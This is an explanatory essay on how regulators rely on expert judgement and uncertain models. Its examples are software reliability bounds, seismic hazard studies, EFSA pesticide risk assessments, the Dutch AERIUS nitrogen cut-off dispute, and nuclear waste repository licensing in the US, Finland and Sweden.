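The supported figure can never be smaller than the doubt x. An expert who believes the figure is one in 10,000 needs 99.91 per cent confidence in that belief to support a figure of one in 1,000. Supporting one in a billion requires a doubt below one in a billion, however strong the claim. Nobody at Sizewell recorded how confident the assessors were, so there is no way to tell whether they reached 99.91 per cent.

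Testing relaxes the bound quickly. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert starts 99 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands.

| Tests without a failure | Failure probability the expert can claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 |

A single success rules out a system that always fails, and further successes make other very bad systems implausible. But fifty tests without a failure show, on their own, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 17, at 95 per cent confidence. The much stronger final claim of 0.00057 relies mostly on the expert's 99 per cent, and is unjustified if that figure was unjustified.

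The claim also never falls below the expert's initial 0.0005 unless the expert gives some probability to the software being perfect. If that probability is 50%, 1,000 tests without a failure reduce the claim to 0.00019. Bishop and colleagues think engineers would find it more natural to judge the probability of perfection than the probability of some tiny failure rate, since a simple, formally checked program might really contain no faults. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao later look for conservative bounds on claims such as "proven in use".

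For a waste repository there are no repeated demands to test, so the expert's initial estimate of doubt cannot be revised that way. It therefore matters how regulators obtain such judgements and how reliable the judgements are.

### Earthquakes and the range of defensible views

In the 1980s two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Both relied on experts, and their results differed significantly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute asked a seven-member group, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), how to improve such studies, and the NRC published the committee's procedure in 1997. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) is the current version. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, US plant owners used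 the procedure to reassess the earthquake hazard at their sites.

In a Level 3 study, the third of four levels of effort, a team of specialists collects the data and models that might be relevant. Proponents of rival models defend them against each other at a workshop. The team then builds its own combined model, with weights on the alternatives, and presents a draft at another workshop. A separate panel reviews the work throughout, and the study isn't finished until the panel confirms in writing that the team considered the evidence fairly and justified its choices.

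The aim is to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it and its outer limits. Experts are supposed to learn from each other and change their minds, rather than just state their probabilities as in classical elicitation.

The weights can greatly affect the estimate. In an invented example, three models of ground shaking predict that earthquakes will exceed the plant's design 1, 3 and 10 times in 100,000 years. The team gives them weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so the weighted mean is 3.4 times in 100,000 years. The model with the lowest weight contributes 59 per cent of that mean. If the team drops this model as indefensible and rescales the other two weights, the mean falls to about 1.8.

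Under the guidelines, teams should leave out models they consider indefensible, not keep them at a low weight for the sake of inclusiveness. This stops an eccentric theory from dominating the answer. It also makes the result depend heavily on what the team considers defensible, and a view that few specialists hold today may be correct. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that the ranges tend to be too narrow, partly because people underestimate what they don't know and partly because published models may not cover all the possibilities. It also accepts that no quantitative test can show that a study has captured the right range. Confidence in the result therefore depends on confidence in the procedure, which is weaker support than a record of successful predictions.

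### Scoring the experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that uses a record of each expert's accuracy. Besides the questions of interest, the analyst asks each expert test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question. If the expert is well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the true values should fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

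The analyst calculates the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly by chance, and separately scores how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can be right by giving a wide enough range. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose one expert's ranges miss 8 of 20 true values. A well-calibrated expert would miss 2 on average, and would miss 8 or more only about 4 times in 10,000, so the expert who missed 8 gets no weight.

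Bad calibration is common. Alpert and Raiffa asked students general questions and had them give ranges they were 98 per cent sure contained the true value, and roughly 40 per cent of the values fell outside. Specialists also vary in how well they judge uncertainty. *Expert Forecasting With and Without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) analysed 530 experts answering 580 test questions from their own fields, and found differences in performance far too large to be luck. Compared with averaging the experts' best guesses, combining their full distributions with equal weights improved the point predictions by 46 per cent, and weighting the distributions by test performance improved them by 65 per cent. Much of the gain therefore came from asking for distributions instead of only best guesses.

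A good score is weak evidence that an expert can estimate the probabilities in the formula of Ord and colleagues. Twenty questions can show that an expert's 90 per cent ranges are too narrow. But an analyst would need about 3,000 one-in-a-thousand judgements without a miss to check that they are wrong no more than once in a thousand times, by the same calculation used for failure-free tests. The test questions also need known answers, so they are about past earthquakes or rock that has already been drilled. An expert who answers them well may still be poor at predicting how a repository will behave over the next hundred thousand years.

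### How EFSA divides the work

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises EU regulators on risks in food, made uncertainty analysis compulsory in all its scientific assessments in 2018. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) explains the approach. Assessors go through every part of an assessment and list what might be wrong with it. They needn't put a number on each item, but for as many items as possible they should express the combined effect as a probability or range, using calculation where they can and expert judgement for the rest.

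Assessors describe in writing any uncertainty they can't include in the overall probability. They must also state what they assumed about it, because the probability is conditional on those assumptions. Neither the probability nor the description covers unknown unknowns. The overall probability is therefore still a P(X|A), though A covers fewer assumptions than it did in the model.

*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) lists eight forms the result can take, including an approximate probability, such as "more than 90 per cent", and a finding that the assessment is inconclusive.

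### Pesticides: a model's answer reversed

EFSA put this into practice in 2020, in an assessment of how pesticide residues in food combine to affect the nervous system. *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have acute effects* (Craig, Dujardin et al., 2020) covers 2014 to 2016 and uses official measurements of residues in 30 plant foods and diet surveys of ten groups of adults, children and toddlers. It examines two effects, impaired movement and the blocking of acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves depend on.

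For each pesticide, the model divides the dose that caused no observed harm in toxicity studies by the dose a person eats. This ratio is the margin of exposure. The combined margin for several pesticides is 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their margins, so two pesticides with margins of 200 and 300 have a combined margin of 1/(1/200 + 1/300) = 120. EU governments had agreed to consider action if the combined margin fell below 100 at the 99.9th percentile of exposure, which would mean that more than one daily diet in a thousand had a combined margin below 100.

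For the enzyme effect, eight of the ten groups were below 100, including German adults at about 95 and Dutch toddlers at 40. Taken literally, the model's results warranted regulatory attention.

But governments had chosen cautious assumptions on purpose. Where data on cooking or processing were missing, the model assumed that all the pesticide stayed in the food. Other simplifications lowered the estimated risk, because the model left out the breakdown products of pesticides and all animal foods. Craig and colleagues listed 34 sources of uncertainty and had five specialists, three in exposure and two in toxicology, judge how the margin would change if each were replaced by perfect information.

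The specialists then judged the combined effect, first alone and then together, under a facilitator. Two more toxicologists joined before the group met, which made seven. For the enzyme effect, the exposure specialists agreed that perfect information would multiply the margin by between 0.9 and 3, with a 65 per cent chance that the factor was above 1.5 and a 30 per cent chance that it was above 2. The toxicologists produced their own distribution. A computer multiplied random draws from both distributions by the model's results, which gave ten million adjusted margins for each group. Finally, the specialists considered whether the errors might be linked and whether judgements made for German adults fitted the other groups, and settled on a probability for each.

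The adjusted margins were about four to five times the model's. Craig and colleagues concluded that exposure had not reached the threshold in any group, with these degrees of certainty:

| Certainty | Enzyme effect | Movement effect |
|---|---|---|
| Over 99% | 4 adult groups | 4 adult groups, 1 of children |
| Over 95% | 2 of children, 1 of toddlers | 2 of children, 3 of toddlers |
| Over 90% | 1 of children, 1 of toddlers | none |
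| Over 80% | 1 of toddlers | none |

The judgement of seven people changed the model's result from mostly failing to passing everywhere. A rerun of the model independently supports the direction of that change. When the analysts made the opposite assumption, that no residue survives processing where data are missing, the margins for the enzyme effect rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. Even that extreme assumption produced a smaller increase than the experts' overall factor of four or five. Since the exposure specialists' factor centred on a little under 2, the toxicologists must have supplied a factor of more than 2. One of their reasons was that many studies pumped the pesticide straight into an animal's stomach, which probably overstates its toxicity in food. Readers can inspect the toxicologists' reasons, but nobody has checked the size of the factor against an outcome.

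All seven specialists also helped write the assessment, and their consensus procedure, unlike Cooke's, does not score experts on test questions. Still, a stated certainty of over 80 per cent is modest enough to be believable. A regulator can also use it to decide which toddlers to look at first, which would not be possible with a single verdict of "safe".

Enforcing the existing legal limits on food residues would be a simpler way to reduce much of the risk, and it would help whether or not the experts' adjustment factors are right. When the analysts removed food samples that exceeded those limits, every group's margin for the enzyme effect rose above 100 without any expert adjustment.

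EFSA has kept using the approach. The same team applied it to the thyroid in *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects on the thyroid* (2020). Anastassiadou, Choi and colleagues extended it to longer-term effects on acetylcholinesterase in *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides* (2021).

### Are these numbers invented?

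Critics say such figures look like measurements but are guesses. A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not based on any frequency, and a different guess can change the answer by orders of magnitude. People are also more likely to repeat a number than its caveats. In the EPA's distribution for the value of a human life, which the National Research Council criticised, the arithmetic made ignorance look like knowledge. EFSA's panels tried out its guidance for a year before it became final, and Benford and colleagues report various concerns about quantifying uncertainty, many of them about the role of expert judgement.

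The usual reply is that a decision implies a number anyway. Ord and colleagues illustrate this with the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept an expected loss of at most 1,000 lives from running it, the chance of a disaster that kills all 6.5 billion people then alive has to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, switching the machine on is justified only if the risk of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15 per cent. An official who approves it but refuses to discuss that risk has still acted as if the risk were low enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more generally that when doing nothing is just one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough and contested probabilities.

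Benford and colleagues add that words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different readers. Such words also tend to imply a judgement about whether the risk is acceptable, which the regulator should make, not the scientist.

The reply is correct that silence doesn't avoid the judgement, but its defenders sometimes overstate what it proves. A decision implies only that the risk is above or below a threshold, which depends on how bad the harm is and what would be lost by refusing. It does not imply that anyone knows the risk to one significant figure. The reply is also stronger under some laws than others. A regulator who has to compare a risk with a numerical guideline needs a number for the whole risk, including the part outside the model, but an authority applying the Waddenzee test does not, because it can refuse on a reasonable doubt without giving that doubt a probability.

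When a number is needed, giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure. In the one-in-a-billion example, the defensible totals ran from 2 in a billion to one in 10,000, depending on the risk assumed if there is a flaw. That whole range meets an acceptance criterion of one in 1,000, so the assumption doesn't affect the decision. But if the criterion is one in a million, approval depends on that assumption, and the regulator should know this before signing the permit.

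## When is a model too uncertain to base a permit on?

A regulator can declare a model's result too uncertain to use instead of putting a range on its error. The permit may then depend on whether the regulator treats the project's effect as zero or as unknown. The Dutch have argued about this for years over the model they use for nitrogen permits.

Livestock manure gives off ammonia, and engines and furnaces give off nitrogen oxides. Both carry nitrogen through the air to nature reserves, where too much of it harms plants adapted to poor soil. Many protected Dutch sites already receive more than their critical deposition value, the level above which nitrogen may damage them. Under the Habitats Directive, a new barn or road near such a site can go ahead only if it is beyond reasonable scientific doubt that it will not harm the site.

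From 2015, a national programme exempted projects with small deposits. The highest Dutch court for permit disputes ended the exemption in 2019 because the government had not adequately assessed the exempted projects' combined deposit in advance. Authorities now judge each project separately, so the decision on a single barn depends heavily on the model's prediction for that barn.

### How AERIUS Calculator predicts a deposit

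Dutch rules prescribe one program for this calculation, AERIUS Calculator. The applicant enters the type, size and location of the source. The program combines these with the weather, the roughness of the terrain and the distance to the reserve, and calculates how much nitrogen lands each year on each protected hectare within 25 kilometres. It gives one figure per hectare, in moles of nitrogen (14 grams each), without an uncertainty range. If a source doubles its emissions, the calculated deposit doubles on every hectare.

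The program counts any result below 0.005 mol per hectare per year as zero and rounds a result of exactly 0.005 up to 0.01. That limit equals 70 milligrams of nitrogen a year spread over 10,000 square metres. The Raad van State (2025), the Dutch Council of State, explains that a project needs no permit if objective data rule out a significant effect on the site, alone or together with other projects. But Dutch judges assume that any extra nitrogen on an overloaded site may do harm unless research shows otherwise, so a project with a result of 0.01 can need a full assessment and a permit. According to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet* (2026), the limit is so low that in practice any project that emits nitrogen needs a permit.

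Petersen (2025), in *Expertoordeel rekenkundige ondergrens bij project-specifieke berekeningen van stikstofdeposities*, says experts at RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, chose the limit for practical reasons, because calculating with more decimals made the system unstable and very slow. RIVM says it deliberately kept the limit as low as possible so that permits would not add nitrogen to overloaded sites. Both explanations may be true, and neither Petersen nor RIVM claims that the model is accurate to 0.005 mol.

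### The Hordijk committee: not fit for purpose, but keep the limit

In June 2020 an advisory committee led by Leen Hordijk concluded that AERIUS Calculator was not fit for deciding permits, for two reasons. The policy required far more detail than the science could provide, since the uncertainty in a project's deposit on a single hectare was many times the limit. The program also used different models for roads and barns, and counted nitrogen oxides from traffic only within five kilometres of the road.

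The committee still wanted to keep a strict limit for the time being. Without one, many small extra emissions could add up to a large rise in deposits, and the committee thought precaution required preventing this. It expected the limit could rise once the government had an ambitious policy with binding national targets for cutting emissions at the source.

The two conclusions are compatible. A limit close to zero works as a rule against adding nitrogen to overloaded sites, which does not require an accurate model. However, it gives applicants a figure that looks precise but that nobody can defend as a measurement.

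The committee also suggested averaging the deposit over a cluster of hectares with the same habitat type, which would reduce the false precision without ignoring small sources. The government has not adopted this, although it later addressed the unequal treatment of roads and barns.

### Petersen's argument for a cut-off

Arthur Petersen, a specialist in scientific method at University College London, thinks the limit should be a hundred times higher. He wrote his January 2025 opinion for the agriculture ministry, after 15 institutes and individuals had reviewed an earlier version. His argument runs as follows:

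1. A model has a range of valid use, which depends on the purpose. Outside that range its results offer only false certainty.
2. A regulator may hold a project responsible for a deposit only if the deposit can be traced to that project.
3. Below 1 mol per hectare per year, nobody can tell a project's deposit from zero with enough confidence, so nobody can trace it.
4. Permit decisions should therefore count results below 1 mol as zero.

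The first step is hard to dispute. It is close to Parker's view that a model has to be adequate for a purpose, and the Hordijk committee had already found that this model was not.

The figure in the third step is based on what instruments can detect. TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, found that measured ammonia concentrations typically differ from modelled ones by 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre. If ammonia settles at a typical speed of one centimetre per second, that difference amounts to about 158 grams per hectare over a year, or 9.3 mol. Other estimates of the smallest detectable deposit range from 6 to 35 mol, so Petersen takes 10 mol as the order of magnitude. He sets the cut-off at a tenth of that, 1 mol, so that it will stay below what instruments can detect for many years, even if they improve. Germany and Ireland use a cut-off of 21 mol.

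Dividing by ten is cautious, but it weakens the argument. Instruments cannot reliably detect a deposit of 2 mol either, yet Petersen would still count it against a project. If a result is worthless whenever the deposit is undetectable, the cut-off should be about 10 mol. If a result of 2 mol is usable anyway, discarding a result of 0.4 mol needs another justification. Petersen acknowledges that the figure requires expert judgement and is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

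TNO and the University of Amsterdam tried to derive a cut-off from the model itself, using its uncertainty and the noise in the total deposit, but reported in August 2024 that neither method worked. They recommended field experiments to reduce the uncertainty first. They mentioned Petersen's approach, which uses the detection limit, only as a possible direction for further thought. They also noted that the cut-offs in neighbouring countries are not based purely on science.

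PBL (2025), the government's environmental assessment agency, reviewed Petersen's opinion. It objected to the Dutch name for the cut-off, which translates as "calculation limit", because the name implies that calculated deposits below it have no scientific value. PBL considers AERIUS an accurate model, and says that its accuracy is separate from the smallest deposit anyone can validly detect.

### The Council of State's reply

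The minister asked the Raad van State whether a cut-off of 1 mol would be lawful. One division of this body advises the government, and another is the court that ended the exemption in 2019. In its May 2025 reply, the advisory division declined to judge the science, but it did not accept that an undetectable deposit could count as zero. Nitrogen that can't be measured may still be there, and it may still be possible to calculate the deposit reasonably well.

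This reply is strong because deposits are proportional to emissions. Suppose measurements confirm that a large farm deposits 40 mol a year on a certain hectare. A barn on the same spot with a hundredth of the farm's emissions, released in the same way, would deposit 0.4 mol. No instrument could detect that, but the evidence for the estimate is the same as for the large farm. The Raad van State notes that the relative uncertainty is as large for big sources as for small ones. If it is a factor of three, the barn's true deposit lies between about 0.13 and 1.2 mol, so replacing the estimate with zero would certainly understate it.

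Petersen's claim is about whether the nitrogen can be traced, not whether it lands somewhere. He points out that results for a single hectare can be wrong by more than a factor of two or three even when the deposit is large. That is a good reason to distrust all single-hectare results, as the Hordijk committee did, but not to distrust the small ones more than the large ones.

A higher limit would not make borderline decisions less arbitrary either. Under the present limit, a project with a result of 0.004 is exempt and one with 0.006 is not, although the model can't reliably determine which deposits more. With a limit of 0.5, the same would be true of projects at 0.4 and 0.6.

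The Raad van State called the proposal legally vulnerable. It expected opponents to challenge the cut-off in court, where the authority would have to show, from the best available science, that a project below 1 mol could not harm the particular site, even in combination with other projects. Scientists do not fully agree on the cut-off. Judges might also treat it as a policy exemption like the one they struck down in 2019, which also used 1 mol. Petersen calls this a coincidence, since the old figure was a policy choice and his comes from the detection limit. If judges did treat the cut-off as a policy exemption, the government would have to assess the combined deposit of all exempt projects in advance, and any protective measures it relied on would already have to be in place.

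### Five hundred deposits of 0.4 mol

Suppose that 500 projects around a reserve each deposit 0.4 mol a year on the same hectare. Under the cut-off, each counts as zero and needs no permit, so the calculated total is also zero. The hectare actually receives 500 × 0.4 = 200 mol, or 2.8 kilograms of nitrogen, a year. This is twenty times the detection limit of 10 mol, so instruments could detect the total but not any single project's contribution.

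The total may also be much more certain than the parts. Suppose 500 estimates of 0.4 mol each add up to 200 mol. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4 mol, as large as the estimate, most of the errors cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is 0.4 × √500, or about 9 mol. If all the estimates share one error, for instance because the model's settling speed is wrong by a factor of three, the errors do not cancel and the total could be anywhere between 67 and 600 mol, but even then it is not close to zero.

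Real projects would not all affect the same hectare equally, because deposits decrease with distance. Petersen and Chris Backes of Utrecht University have since examined the legal side in *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid* (2026). They cite a study for the Dutch provinces, according to which the cut-off would raise the average load on reserves only very slightly and leave the forecast for 2030 unchanged. The extra deposits could still be meaningful locally. Most would come from livestock farms that already have unused rights to keep more animals but cannot expand now, solely because of the nitrogen rules.

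In his 2025 opinion, Petersen answered that if nobody can trace an effect to a single project, that project's assessment has nothing to add up. The small deposits would still count in the national totals, which the state must reduce under other parts of the directive. This position is coherent, but it shifts the duty to prevent harm from the applicant to the state.

The state has a poor record on this. In January 2025 a court in The Hague ordered it to meet its own legal target of bringing half of the nitrogen-sensitive area below the critical value by the end of 2030. Backes and Petersen say the policies settled to date fall far short of that target. The state also could not monitor the effect of the cut-off separately, because nobody would have to report projects below it.

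### Why did the court accept a distance limit of 25 kilometres?

In 2021 the government decided that AERIUS Calculator would ignore deposits more than 25 kilometres from the source, because results at greater distances were too unreliable. Until then the program had calculated deposits from most sources at any distance. The limit has the same problem as Petersen's cut-off, because many distant sources can together deposit a substantial amount. The Raad van State nevertheless accepted the limit in April 2023, in a case about the ViA15 motorway, ruling that it reflected the best available science.

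Supporters of the cut-off rely heavily on this ruling. The advisory division warned them against doing so, because the uncertainties at long range differ in kind from those close to a source. It did not elaborate, but one difference is that the model may be wrong about where the nitrogen goes far from the source, while a small source close to a reserve is no harder to model than a large one in the same place.

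The politics were different as well. When the government introduced the distance limit, it promised extra emission cuts to offset any increase in deposits. The judges did not discuss this promise in their judgment, though Backes and Petersen think it may have influenced them.

### From the January 2026 paper to the planned cut-off

By 2026 the proposal was more specific. AERIUS would round results to whole moles, so anything below 0.5 would become zero. Backes and Petersen assumed for the sake of argument that scientists broadly agree on this figure, and asked whether a court would then have to accept it.

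Backes and Petersen found two ways judges could reason, and could not predict which would prevail. Judges could hold that permit decisions need not consider such small deposits if no model can trace them to a source, as happened with the distance limit. Or they could hold that an authority must be able to exclude harm, and that the lack of a reliable model does not exclude it. On the second view, the cut-off is a worse method than the present limit because it systematically underestimates deposits.

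The second seems closer to the directive. As Backes and Petersen put it, the judge asks which method best rules out harm to the site, not which best links an emission to a deposit. A model can be too uncertain to link an emission to a deposit and still be the best one available for ruling out harm. So it makes sense to reject a model as too uncertain only if its error could change the answer to the legal question and its replacement would give a better answer. When the site is already overloaded, for example, replacing an estimate of 0.4 with zero is a poor way to rule out harm.

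Backes and Petersen strongly recommend introducing the cut-off only together with measures that prevent local increases, such as fixed emission ceilings for livestock farms. A court could then accept the cut-off on either line of reasoning. Their recommendation goes further than Petersen's opinion of a year earlier, in which he wrote that a scientific cut-off, unlike a policy exemption, did not legally require such measures for individual permits.

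Six members of parliament have pressed for faster action. Their motion of 16 June 2026, *Motie van het lid Boomsma c.s* (Boomsma, 2026), proposed that the government adopt a cut-off of at least 0.5 mol, preferably before January and by 1 July 2027 at the latest. They said there was broad scientific agreement on the figure. They also argued that limits on livestock numbers would prevent larger emissions, and that national measures could offset any small cumulative effects.

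Ten days later the cabinet promised a higher cut-off by the end of 2027, and on 3 November it brought the date forward to 1 July 2027 (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar*, 2026). According to Blik op Nieuws' *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar*, that date depends on the new emission targets and the package of measures being final first, and on rules against regional increases in nitrogen deposition being in force.

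The agriculture minister, Jaimi van Essen, wants to stop the numbers of goats, calves and beef cattle from rising. He also wants to prevent many small projects from getting approval one after another, a rule aimed at the problem of the 500 projects. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil eerder kleine stikstofuitstoot vergunningvrij* reports that he expects these conditions to cover the legal risks, while legal experts fear that a judge will quickly reject the cut-off. In a letter of 24 November, published as 1848.nl's *Gevolgen bij laat aannemen ontwerpbegroting LVVN en spoedwet emissiedoelen* (2026), he asked parliament to deal with the bill on emission targets quickly. Until the conditions are met, the limit stays at 0.005 mol.

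### Who gains when a result counts as zero?

Applicants with small deposits would gain most, including housebuilders, livestock farms with room to expand, and the businesses that the old programme had exempted, which have lacked a valid permit since 2019 through no fault of their own. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the then agriculture minister argued that an individual business should not be held responsible on the basis of false certainty. This is fair, because a figure of 0.01 mol is weak evidence against anyone. But an overloaded reserve then bears the error unless the state cuts emissions elsewhere, and much of the burden of those cuts would fall on other farmers.

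The method of setting model results aside also affects which applicants benefit. *Vragen van het lid Hertzberger* (Hertzberger and Van der Wal-Zeggelink, 2024), a January 2024 exchange between a member of parliament and the nitrogen minister, discusses whether the distance limit mainly helps roads and industry and hardly helps livestock farming. Such a difference would be physically plausible, because the nitrogen oxides from roads and industry generally travel further than the ammonia from livestock. A cut-off by size helps small sources of both pollutants.

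Some applicants could be worse off. A developer can sometimes obtain a permit by paying an existing farm to stop and subtracting the farm's deposit from its own, but if the farm's deposit counts as zero, there is nothing to subtract. The agriculture ministry asked for a map of the places where this could happen because no existing business deposits more than 1 mol there. RIVM's *Effect op mogelijkheden voor extern salderen bij invoering van rekenkundige ondergrens* (2025) addresses that request. Farms that already have permits could also be worse off. Environmental groups and others are asking provinces to withdraw such permits near declining reserves, and Backes and Petersen expect that any local rise in deposits would make those requests harder to refuse.

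Rejecting a model helps the applicant here only because the proposal replaces the rejected result with zero. If judges follow the second line of reasoning, the lack of a reliable result leaves a doubt about harm, which the applicant must remove to get the permit. US law on endangered species has the opposite default, as the *Maine Lobstermen* ruling showed.

The applicants' gain may also be temporary. A project below the cut-off has no permit for anyone to challenge, so the courts will probably first test the cut-off when an opponent asks the authorities to act against a barn that is already standing. If they reject it, the barn's owner will be in the same position as the businesses that relied on the exemption before 2019.

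## What protects the public when the prediction behind a licence is wrong?

A Dutch authority that has underestimated the nitrogen from a barn can still order the farmer to keep fewer animals. The regulator of a nuclear waste repository may never learn of an error, because a leak could begin tens of thousands of years after the waste is buried. Most of the protection therefore has to be in place before anyone closes the tunnels. Errors in the models used for reactors and banks sometimes come to light within years or even days, and several such cases have shown which protections work.

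### How a repository model gets from a container to a dose

Engineers call the predictive model for a repository a performance assessment. Analysts start with a long list of things that might affect the site, such as earthquakes, a wetter climate, corrosion of the containers and people drilling for water. They discard those that are too unlikely or would make no difference, and combine the rest into scenarios. For the repository planned at Yucca Mountain, US rules allow them to discard anything with less than one chance in 100 million of happening in a given year.

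For each scenario, the model calculates when water gets into the containers and how fast it dissolves the waste (the release). It then calculates how long groundwater takes to carry the dissolved material to where people live (the transport), and how much radiation a person there receives from drinking the water and eating crops grown with it (the dose). Radioactive material decays on the way, so slow groundwater protects people even after a container has failed.

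US rules give doses in millirem, and an average American receives about 300 a year from natural sources. In an invented example, a container fails and leaks material that would give a neighbour 32 millirem a year if it arrived immediately. The material has a half-life of 20,000 years and takes 100,000 years, or five half-lives, to reach the neighbour's well, so the dose is 32 / 2⁵ = 1 millirem a year. If the site survey missed a fracture that cuts the journey to 20,000 years, only one half-life passes and the dose is 16 millirem a year.

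Analysts then weight the scenarios by their probability. Suppose the ordinary dose is 1 millirem, but there is a 1 per cent chance of an earthquake that breaks many containers and leads to a dose of 500 millirem. The mean dose is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 500, or about 6 millirem, and the regulator compares this mean with the limit. Most of the mean comes from an earthquake that will probably never happen. Doubling the chance of the earthquake adds about five times as much to the mean as doubling the ordinary dose.

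US rules use conventions about human behaviour instead of predictions. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* notes that the National Academy of Sciences found no scientific basis for predicting human behaviour thousands of years ahead. Under the rules, the applicant assumes that a driller will bore through a waste container, and calculates the ordinary dose for an imaginary neighbour who eats and drinks as people near the site do today. These conventions make the calculation possible, but they are not evidence of how people will live there.

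### Ten thousand years or a million?

The EPA's 2001 standards for Yucca Mountain limited the dose to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. In the example of the failed container, the applicant would have passed even with the missed fracture and a dose a hundred times higher, because nothing reaches the well for 20,000 years.

Congress had told the EPA to make its standards "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy had recommended a limit that applied at the time of peak risk, which could come long after 10,000 years, so the D.C. Circuit (2004) struck down the EPA's 10,000-year period. The judges were enforcing an instruction from Congress, as the same court did two decades later in the right whale case. The EPA points out that they did not find that its standards failed to protect the public.

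The EPA's revised rule (2008) kept the limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and set a limit of 100 millirem a year from then until one million years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009) added the new limit to the licensing rules, which require the applicant to show a "reasonable expectation" of meeting it.

The limit is therefore almost seven times looser in the period when the prediction is least reliable. A dose of 16 millirem does a person the same harm in year 20,000 as in year 9,000, and greater uncertainty is usually a reason to want more margin. Defenders can reply that 100 millirem is the usual international limit for exposing the public, and that a tighter figure would imply a precision no model has over a million years. Even with the looser limit, the longer period seems an improvement. An applicant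 could have passed under the old rule with containers that lasted 10,000 years and then all failed, but now has to model what happens after that.

Nobody has yet ruled on whether Yucca Mountain meets either limit. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008 and tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and the NRC suspended the proceedings in 2011 as funding ran out.

### Finland licenses a repository in stages

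On 22 October 2026, Finland's government granted the world's first operating licence for a used-fuel repository (Posiva, *Historiallinen päätös*, 2026). Posiva belongs to two power companies. Its repository at Olkiluoto lies about 430 metres down in the bedrock and will hold the fuel in copper canisters, each surrounded by clay. STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, assessed the repository's safety over at least 100,000 years and up to a million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026).

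Posiva needed a separate decision at each stage. In 1999 it applied for a decision in principle on a repository near the Olkiluoto power plant, one of four candidate sites, and STUK, the regulator, appraised the proposal. STUK (2015) assessed the construction plans, and the government licensed the building work that November. By the time Posiva applied for the operating licence in 2021, it had more to show than plans, and some of the plans had changed. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reports that the company replaced its original choice of clay, so STUK had to reassess the effect on long-term safety. A single licence granted at the start would have been based on the original clay.

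An obvious objection to deciding in stages is that the tunnels already exist by the time of the last decision, which makes it very hard to refuse their use. Critics said the same of finished reactors after Three Mile Island. The Finnish record only partly answers this objection. STUK could clearly hold up the timetable, since the ministry wanted its opinion by the end of 2023, had to extend the deadline repeatedly, and did not receive it until August 2026. Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review* puts the regulator's effort since 2000 at more than 250 person-years. It is harder to say whether STUK could have stopped the project, because it never tried.

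World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva can't start under the October licence until STUK has inspected the facility, and that it must submit an updated long-term safety case within ten years. STUK can also demand corrections during operation, according to Finland's economy ministry (TEM, 2026). The licence runs to the end of 2070, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026), but Posiva expects to keep burying fuel until the 2120s, so a future government will have to decide whether the evidence still supports the repository.

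### Sweden and the copper canisters

Sweden plans a repository of the same kind at Forsmark, where the dispute is whether the copper canisters will last. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel* reports that the authority endorsed the project on 23 January 2018, the same day an environmental court said it would accept the project only with more evidence on the canisters. The applicant, SKB, sent more evidence in 2019. In 2021 the authority reviewed two new studies of the canister materials and concluded that they raised nothing it had not already considered. The government granted the licence in January 2022.

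taz's *Endlagersuche in Skandinavien* (2026) reports that some corrosion experts still fear leaks after as little as 100 years, when the canisters are supposed to keep the waste in for about 100,000. This is model uncertainty in an extreme form, since the two sides differ by a factor of a thousand on the life of the most important barrier.

The licence requires the authority to review the project step by step. SKB has started work on the surface, and it will be ten years before the first canister can go in, according to World Nuclear News' *Sweden breaks ground for used fuel repository*. But SKB cannot tunnel until the authority approves a preliminary safety report, which SKB submitted in January 2025. By spring 2026 the authority had sent out draft conditions for comment, according to Östhammar Municipality, where Forsmark lies, and opponents had appealed against the separate environmental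 permit. SKB will need approval for a renewed safety report before it can even begin trial operation.

### Taking the waste out again, and recertifying it every five years

A later review is of little use if the regulator can't act on what it finds. For this reason, the NRC's rules for Yucca Mountain require a design that lets the operator retrieve the waste at any time in the first 50 years. Rosendahl reported in *Finland approves underground nuclear waste storage plan* that Posiva had to analyse retrieval again before it could operate its repository.

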